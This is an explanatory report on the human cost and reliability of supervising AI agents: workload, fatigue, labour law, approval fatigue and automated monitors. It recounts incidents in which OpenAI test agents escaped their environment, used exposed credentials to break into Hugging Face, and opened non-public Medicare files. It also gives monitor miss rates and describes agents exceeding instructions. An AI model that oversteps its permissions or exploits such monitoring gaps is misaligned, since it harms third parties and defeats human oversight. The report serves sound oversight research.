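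Broader evidence that people take on extra tasks comes from *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a survey of 412 employees at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. In 58 percent of their ratings of coding agents, respondents said they had done tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Of the 44 answers that described such work in detail, about a third concerned unfamiliar code or technology, and a quarter concerned jobs the person would have put off or given to someone else. Only one respondent said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

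Managers may also be doing more of the kind of work their staff do. At the company that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues estimated that managers opened about 86 percent more pull requests after they began using AI, compared with 27 percent more for junior engineers. The researchers think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. The managers presumably still had their other duties.

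Some of the extra work falls on colleagues. In the JetBrains survey, 55 percent of the 299 people who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads reported this more often than other staff.

### Strain from overseeing AI

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. BCG asked whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Of the respondents who used AI, 14 percent said yes. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and slower decisions.

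ITPro reports that the share was 26 percent in marketing, 19 percent in human resources, 18 percent in software and about 9 percent among managers and leaders. In legal departments it was 6 percent. These differences are uncertain because 14 percent of the sample is at most 208 people, so the figure for any one department may depend on a few answers.

According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, people whose work required close oversight of AI reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Those with "brain fry" reported 39 percent more major errors, and 34 percent of them intended to quit, compared with 25 percent of the others.

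BCG found that self-rated productivity rose as people went from one AI tool to two, peaked at three and fell among those who used four or more. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive, reached a similar limit from experience and told The Irish Times that he runs no more than two or three agents at once. The limits aren't quite the same, because BCG counted tools, and one tool can run many agents.

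BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. Its survey shows only associations between people's own answers, and someone with an overloaded job may use more tools, make more mistakes and want to leave for reasons that have little to do with AI. The survey question also defined the fatigue as caused by AI, so anyone who answered yes was blaming AI for it.

In the same survey, respondents who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15 percent lower burnout scores. Burnout here means emotional exhaustion, while "brain fry" means mental overload, so a person could have less burnout but more "brain fry". Fatigue scores were 28 percent lower at organisations that valued work-life balance. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that "brain fry" was also less common where managers provided training and support.

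Among technical staff at JetBrains, 51 percent found that agents reduced their mental load and 31 percent found that agents increased it. These staff build AI tools and use them by choice, so their view may be unusually favourable. Their answers also suggest that time saved and mental effort are only weakly related. The correlation between hours saved and mental load was 0.11, and one respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired."

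### Which work stays with people

A job can become more tiring without longer hours if agents take the easy requests. For example, a support worker might spend 400 minutes a day on 50 simple requests at 4 minutes each and 10 difficult ones at 20 minutes each. If an agent takes over every simple request and difficult ones fill the freed time, the worker handles 20 difficult requests a day, with no easy ones in between. The employer would record a drop in output from 60 requests to 20, although the worker spends just as long on harder problems.

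None of the studies in this section measured such a shift in a call centre, and the evidence from software is mixed. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by type and estimated how much each type grew with AI use. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, new features grew 2.1-fold, and routine maintenance grew 1.9-fold, about as much as pull requests overall. Developers therefore remained responsible for many routine changes, but AI wrote more of them, which leaves developers with less typing and more directing and checking.

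Sinda Khenine, an engineer at the appliance maker Electrolux, described in Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* how her job has shifted towards managing AI agents. She chooses the models, sets their rules, checks their work and combines the results. Agents have helped her write more code and start a company, but she spends less time on the hands-on engineering that drew her to the job. She also manages people, and said agents can be more demanding.

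Others prefer the new mix. When Agarwal and colleagues sorted 74 answers about the main value of agents, 31 percent concerned speed and 30 percent concerned work in unfamiliar areas. One respondent said they could now "try things that I was scared to try". Whether a job becomes more interesting probably depends on which part of it the person enjoyed before.

Outside software, the best evidence on how AI changes tasks comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations in late 2024, including accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers and teachers. About 8 percent of chatbot users had entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. Where employers actively promoted AI, the share was 17 percent. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks. Most users (85 percent) put the time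 they saved into other parts of their job.

For healthcare, the only evidence is what workers expect. In a small interview study, *AI in the Workplace* (2026), five healthcare workers who worked 50 to 75 hours a week thought AI would shorten their hours. Three others expected no change in hours because they would still be responsible for their patients, though they thought the work would be less strenuous.

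### Do people work longer?

He et al. have the most detailed time records. They compared the times at which developers opened pull requests, saved code and wrote reviews in early 2025 with those in April 2026.

| Average per developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
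| Hours from first to last activity of the day | 4.7 | 5.6 |

All four measures rose, but weekend work was still rare, at about one day every seven weeks. The researchers warn that the figures overstate any change in hours, because someone who produces twice as much in the same eight hours leaves more timestamps and so appears active for longer. An agent could also save code after its user has gone home. Such automated activity probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the pattern was the same when He and colleagues counted only new pull requests and written reviews, which they say agents do not author.

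Multitudes, a company that tracks software teams, found that merged pull requests rose by 27.2 percent and code saved outside normal hours by 19.6 percent among more than 500 developers, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. If all saved code grew as fast as pull requests, the share saved outside normal hours fell slightly. The founder of Multitudes still believes hours rose, because developers said in interviews that they felt pressure to produce more.

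*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2 percent of saved changes to public code involving AI fell outside working hours, only slightly more than the 35.8 percent of those written by people alone. It found no consistent difference at weekends.

Data from other office work are mixed. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) uses data from the company's monitoring software at 1,111 organisations, including insurers, law firms and banks. From 2023 to 2025, the average workday fell by nine minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. Average working time on Saturdays rose by 46 percent to 4 hours 37 minutes, presumably counting only people who worked that day. Focus time fell among AI users, but the share of employees at risk of burnout also fell, to 5 percent.

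ActivTrak's most widely reported claim is that time in every category of work software rose by 27 to 346 percent after people adopted AI. This is poor evidence of longer hours. If those categories had filled the whole workday, a day of 8 hours 44 minutes would have grown to more than 11 hours, so they must have covered only part of the day, or people moved work into software that ActivTrak monitors. ActivTrak also sells the monitoring that it recommends.

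Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found a much larger effect in American time diaries, even after leaving out the technology sector. They ranked occupations by how closely their tasks matched AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, the working week in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking lengthened by 3.75 hours relative to that in an occupation a quarter of the way up. However, the diaries end in 2023 and don't record whether anyone used AI. Each person filled in only one day, so the researchers could not follow the same worker over time.

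That last limitation matters because the mix of people in an occupation can change. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also found that average hours rose where exposure to AI had grown more, but only by about 12 minutes a week for each standard deviation of exposure. It traced the rise to changes in who worked in these occupations and to fewer part-time jobs, rather than to longer weeks for individual workers.

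Humlum and Vestergaard tracked individual workers in Danish registers. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users had the same recorded hours, on average, as similar people who did not use chatbots, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than 2 percent. This is strong evidence against a large early effect on contracted or paid hours. It is weaker evidence about evening work, because a salaried teacher who checks a chatbot's output at ten at night may never record that time. It is also weaker evidence about agents, which few people used in 2024.

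Some workers have kept the time they saved. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a representative survey of Korean workers, found that AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers took most of this time as leisure at work and did not increase their output. Ranganathan and Ye saw the opposite, but both findings may be right, since the ambitious technology firm they studied differs from the average Korean workplace.

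The records are stronger evidence of a modest shift of software work into evenings and weekends than of a longer week for everyone who uses AI. None of them separates out people who supervise always-on agents. Those people might work shorter days because the agent runs unattended, or have their sleep interrupted when it requires attention.

### Pay, grade and staffing

Companies often grade managers by how many people report to them, which leaves the value of supervising agents unclear. The human resources specialists who spoke to The Irish Times all agreed that a manager who replaced half the staff with several dozen agents would not take a pay cut. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the software company Altana, thought companies would have to rethink how they pay people. If everyone directs agents, she said, one could argue that everyone has management duties and should be paid accordingly.

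Entrepreneur reports that many workers have so far taken on this supervision without a raise or a new title. The Danish registers are consistent with that. Even chatbot users who had taken on new AI-related tasks earned no more than comparable non-users, although most people in the 11 occupations negotiate their pay every year. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who moved to a new occupation than for other workers, but chatbot use may not be the reason, since people often change jobs for higher pay.

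A grade based on the decisions a person has to make, and the harm a wrong one could cause, would be fairer than one based on the number of agents they supervise. Anyone can start fifty agents that do nothing, and supervising one that makes payments may take more judgement than supervising twenty that sort email. Token use isn't a much better measure. Among JetBrains engineers' weeks with similar numbers of code changes, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. Some companies have nevertheless set minimum spending targets, and BCG's researchers warn that judging people by their AI use could increase mental fatigue.

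In the support example, half as many workers could handle all the difficult cases, but they would have no easy ones left to recover on. Covering nights costs even more, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small firm such as the wholesaler is unlikely to hire four people to watch an invoice agent, and is more likely to ask the clerk to keep her phone on at night.

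### When a check at night counts as work

The law on such requests predates AI agents. The EU's Working Time Directive classes all time as either working time or rest. It limits the average working week to 48 hours and requires 11 consecutive hours of rest a day. British law has similar limits, though workers can opt out of the 48-hour limit.

Time spent answering an agent is work if the employer requires it. The waiting in between is harder to classify. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Belgian firefighter was working while he waited at home, because he had to reach the station within eight minutes. In 2021 the court explained that all standby time counts as work if the restrictions very significantly limit how people can use that time. Courts look mainly at how quickly the person must respond and how often calls come.

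If the wholesaler's clerk can leave the agent's report until eight in the morning, her night counts as rest. If the agent sends her several questions a night and she must answer each within minutes, the whole night might count as working time. Five 14-hour nights would then bring her 40-hour week to 110 hours, far above the limit. If only the time she spends answering counts, two ten-minute questions a night would add 1 hour 40 minutes over the five nights. The directive generally leaves pay to national law and contracts, so she may be paid less per hour for standby than for ordinary work, even if all of it counts as working time.

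Short checks can also interrupt the daily rest. A clerk who replies to an agent at 10 p.m. and starts work at 8 a.m. has had only ten consecutive hours off, which on a strict reading breaks the 11-hour rule even if the reply took one minute.

Under US federal law, whether on-call time counts as work depends on whether employees can use it effectively for their own purposes. Unrequested work also counts if the employer knows or has reason to believe that it is happening. An hourly worker who checks an agent every evening could therefore be owed pay, especially since the agent's log shows when she did it. Many salaried professionals and programmers have no right to overtime. The overtime exemption for executives requires them to direct at least two other employees, and supervising agents would not meet that condition.

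Australia gives employees a right to refuse to read or answer contact from their employer outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. Such rules are poorly suited to the evening prompts that Ranganathan and Ye observed, because workers sent them without being asked. It is also unclear whether an alert from an agent that the employee started herself counts as contact from the employer.

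## Why human checking weakens over a long session

An employer that puts a clerk on call to check an agent's work pays for her time whether or not she notices its mistakes. The number she notices depends on how long she has been checking and on the kind of check.

| Kind of check | What the person sees | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed action, such as a command or a payment | Everything, because the action hasn't happened yet |
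| Watching and interrupting | The agent's actions as it takes them | Only the actions still to come |
| Reviewing finished work | The result, such as a report or a code change | The result, but not emails or payments already sent |

People often combine several ways of supervising agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, 52.3 percent said they check the finished result, and 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

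*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) separates failures that nobody notices from failures that people notice too late to stop. In one unnoticed failure, an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that let in people it should have blocked, and the fault went out in more than 170 apps. Summer Yue experienced the second kind when she tried to stop an agent working in her inbox and couldn't.

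### How attention and skill decline

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research on vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something that rarely happens. In this research, which goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people became worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watched. Supervising an agent that is usually right is this kind of task.

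A reliable agent can also make its supervisor complacent, which means checking less than the job requires because the system normally works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the job by hand. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in a thousand actions and its supervisor catches half, leaving 5. If a better version makes 4 errors but the supervisor now catches only one in ten, 3.6 remain. The better version still leaves fewer errors, but the reduction is 28% rather than the 60% that the agent's error rate alone would suggest.

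Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that in medicine this bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. It also says that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. The same conditions apply to someone supervising four generally reliable agents late in the afternoon.

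A supervisor also needs to know what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next, which is called situation awareness. A clerk who matches invoices herself may remember that a supplier has already queried one of them. If she only reads the agent's report, she has to work that out after something goes wrong.

Operators can also lose skills they haven't used for a year, and a night's sleep doesn't restore those skills as it does attention. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how automation takes over the routine work through which operators practise their skills, but leaves them responsible for the unusual cases that need those skills most.

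### From other automation to agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for its argument is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Shown for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests lead people to approve without close attention | Reports on coding agents | Yes |
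| Reviewers rely on shortcuts, such as trusting code that passes its tests | Interviews with developers | Yes, but from their own accounts |
| Supervisors lose situation awareness | Research on other automation, with some developers' accounts | Partly |
| Long use erodes the skill needed to take over | Research on other automation and AI, including chatbots | Mostly inferred |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Related findings about models that flatter users | No, this is a hypothesis |

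The interviews come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Passi is an author of both papers. The study covered 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. It is good evidence that experienced people use these shortcuts, but it can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through.

Salerno and colleagues cite a little direct evidence on skill. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students using coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. This was a short-term effect on learners. To demonstrate the loss of skill Bainbridge described, researchers would need to follow skilled people for months and then ask them to work without an agent.

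The feedback loop in the last row is the most speculative step. If a company treats every approval as a sign of good work, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour plans that are easy to skim rather than easy to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, but Mitchell and colleagues give no example of it happening.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows from approving many routine requests. It is the part of the argument with the most direct evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

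Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The figures it published imply this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
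|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated check alone. People caught 15 percent of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

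People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about having to click something every ten seconds. At that pace, the fiftieth prompt would arrive in just over eight minutes, so the decline may be due more to repetition than to hours of work.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the command appeared after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest.

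Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six people missed the command even early on. Some may have seen no reason to look, since they had no stake in the code and people expect mistakes in a test environment to be harmless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Developers working on their own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6 percent.

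Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment on August 7, 2026, to justify making auto mode the default on several plans a week later. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so wide that bias in the set-up is unlikely to explain all of it, but a test by an outside group, using people's own code, would measure the gap much more reliably.

### People who caught more

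People did considerably better in an independently funded experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

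The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. Only 12 percent blocked a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is a call many people would welcome. By comparison, 79 percent blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the average to 68 percent.

This task was easier in several ways. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants were often reminded to pay attention. Detection depends heavily on how often something is wrong and how clearly the prompt describes it, so neither experiment gives a general rate of human detection.

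Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated decisions by setting rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, and the group blocked only 40 percent of unrequested actions overall. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain.

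### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users also check plans more actively than individual permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of the requests. The 3 percent figure doesn't prove carelessness, because if 98 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would reject two. The 39 percent figure suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect errors, since they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

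*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval formats and found that the most common, a raw command on one line, gives the user the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing file problems and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't make clear what would happen to their files.

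Even a clear prompt may omit information the manager needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a payment of £1,450 to a regular supplier looks fine unless the manager knows that the agent paid the same invoice yesterday.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. A deployer that replaces fifty approval prompts with one plan still needs a person or an automated check to compare the agent's actions with the plan.

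### Watching instead of approving

As users gain experience, they become less likely to approve each step. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

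Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, which is plausible because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. It also lends some support to an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will learn to supervise agents as they learned when to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to follow as they happen.

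The interruption rate doesn't show how well users check the agent's work, because it doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Only some interruptions concern errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of them, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions are probably more committed than those who gave up after ten.

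Monitoring an agent as it works requires the user's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one interview participant described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. By the time such a user looks back, reviewing the finished work may be the only check left.

### Reviewing work that looks right

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested that kind of review with 36 people, who each completed Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants easily identified the faulty code when it visibly failed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident in their judgement.

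Many people who missed the fault had tried to check for errors, but they ran general checks that couldn't reveal it or misread the evidence they saw. Knowing what to test might therefore have helped them more than extra time. Some developers in the Dhanorkar study treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. A developer who does this would accept every defect that the tests don't catch.

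If an agent reports that the totals on an invoice agree, a clerk who adds them up again won't discover that it used the wrong purchase order. She would have to open a few of the original documents, which takes longer but could reveal errors that don't appear in the report.

### Replacing approval with an automated check

In the 1,053-tester experiment, the automated check's detection rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Automated checking also removes most of the interruptions that lead users to switch off protection altogether. By the summer of 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and for those users an automated check should be compared with no check at all.

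Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, and edits within the project folder, go ahead without review. Every other action goes through a quick first stage that either allows or blocks it, with a bias towards blocking. If the first stage blocks an action, a second stage reasons about it in more detail. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it.

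The second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. In tests before the August experiment, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a night would trigger about one false alarm instead of 17.

The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Later testing with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, reduced misses on a set of artificial attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

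Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions may not resemble other sessions.

A person who reads every command could lose protection by switching to auto mode. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for such users, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everyone else, the evidence favours the automated check for routine commands.

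Some designs use an automated check to select actions for a person to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that asking a reviewer who is getting tired to check more actions can make oversight less safe. The rates from Anthropic's experiment illustrate this. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. A person who catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first half and 5 percent in the second has an 11 percent chance of stopping it. If the software passes on only ten suspicious actions, includes the dangerous one 89 percent of the time, and the person keeps the 17 percent rate, the chance rises to 15 percent. It is still low because the person misses most of the dangerous actions they review.

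Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In a third group in Yan's study, a model let eight harmless actions through, and participants reviewed the other ten, which included all seven unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who reviewed all 18.

### Who checks the check

Once software approves the routine actions, a person sees only the exceptions. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person must then understand a long run they may not have followed, which is the loss of situation awareness described above.

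Someone also has to look for errors that the check let through. An automated judge can miss misbehaviour its designers didn't anticipate. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.6 rated a problematic action as not suspicious. The paper proposes software that compares groups of agent runs and shows people behaviour that is unusually common in one group. The software doesn't need a list of faults to look for. People still decide whether the behaviour is a problem, but they examine a few patterns instead of thousands of actions.

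Random audits work less well for rare errors. If one allowed action in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including any. Planting known errors is more informative, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for testing both people and agents. It would let a deployer measure *r*, the share of wrong actions that an approver catches, instead of guessing it. In the earlier example, checking the £18,000 order was worth £90 if the manager caught half of all wrong orders. If the manager caught 13.6 percent, the check would be worth about £24, and at 5 percent it would be worth £9.

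A few planted errors aren't enough to estimate how often a manager catches mistakes. A manager who catches five out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 24 to 76 percent. Planting errors is also a way of monitoring employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies could use the results to judge performance. Staff who expect that may learn to spot the planted errors and pay less attention to everything else.

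Their other proposals include breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. Breaks and rotation address fatigue, but people need to keep doing some of the work themselves to preserve their skill. A clerk who matched invoices by hand one morning a month would give up some of the time the agent saves, but she would be better able to recognise a bad match and to take over if the agent failed.

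## Detecting and stopping errors at night and on weekends

People miss many errors even while they are watching an agent, and at night nobody may be watching at all. The number of harmful or irreversible actions an agent takes before anyone learns of them is

exposure = a × s × D

where a is the number of actions per hour, s is the share of them that are harmful or irreversible, and D is the detection delay, the time between an agent's error and a person learning of it.

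An agent that takes 60 actions an hour from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would take 3,840 actions in 64 hours. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, about 31 of the weekend's actions could not be undone by the time anyone checked them. Most of them may be correct, but if the agent misread a price list on Friday evening, all 31 could repeat that mistake.

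The share of actions that can't be undone varies a lot between jobs. An agent that only watches a server might take no such actions all weekend, while one that answers customers might send an email in every fifth action, or 768 emails in total.

An office open from nine to five on weekdays is empty for 128 of the week's 168 hours. If a fault is equally likely to start at any hour, and staff notice it as soon as they are at work, the average delay before they notice is about 15 hours. The example agent would take roughly 900 actions in that time.

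### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Looking for solutions to their test tasks, the agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to leave the test environment and break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

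| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI noticed |
| June 27 (Saturday) | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 (Sunday) | Another alert followed the failure of an internal server | Responders found that the server had been compromised and took it offline; tests resumed on July 7 |
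| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 11–13 (Saturday to Monday) | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but nobody had identified whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data | OpenAI still saw no link to its tests |
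| July 19 (Sunday) | OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert | Security staff, who did not yet connect it with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compared stolen credentials | Both |

Three warnings had reached OpenAI staff before the break-in, so faster detection alone might not have prevented it. In June, on-call staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but let the test continue. Even after the July 5 alert, incident-response leaders didn't understand the significance of the messages agents were exchanging. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what the company said.

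Agents were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems almost five hours after the July 19 alert, which came at 12:03 UTC. Exposure therefore keeps growing after D ends, until someone stops the agent.

OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if nobody answers.

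The pause rule addresses the June mistake because it now requires stopping when in doubt instead of carrying on. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is easier to make now that the details of the attack are known, and the page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

Hugging Face made a similar change, so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company had taken two days to end the attack after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

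An invoice agent is much less likely to break into another company than agents to which OpenAI had given hacking tasks. But any deployer's on-call staff can misjudge an alert.

### The Medicare portal

The other case took much longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

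| Date (Australian Eastern time) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. (June 18 UTC) | The agent opened the files | Nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody read the email that day |
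| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team found the email in a daily check of the inbox | The security team |
| September 14 | After the weekend, the team began to test whether the report was true | Some of the agency's technology executives |
| September 15 | The team confirmed the flaw in the portal | Services Australia |
| About September 19 | Word reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator | The wider government |

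OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to report it. The agent opened the files late on a Thursday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so office hours don't explain the delay in discovering it. Staff were at work, but they didn't find the incident until they searched old records.

Time zones did matter for the email, because OpenAI sent it at 9:42 a.m. San Francisco time, which was the middle of the night in Australia. The weekend then delayed the agency's checks.

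The exposure formula misses most of the risk from this delay, because the agent had probably finished its task long before August. As far as the documents show, the flaw it had found remained open until mid-September to anyone else who discovered it.

### After the Medicare breach

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and tried to contact their technical counterparts instead of ministers, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie*, citing the BBC. OpenAI now monitors training in real time and raises an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said the company would in future notify those affected without waiting until it fully understood what had happened.

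He also said that these changes had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Even if the 48 hours ran only from discovery, that compares with 29 days in the Medicare case.

In early advice sent to the Prime Minister on October 12, an Australian committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that developers would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

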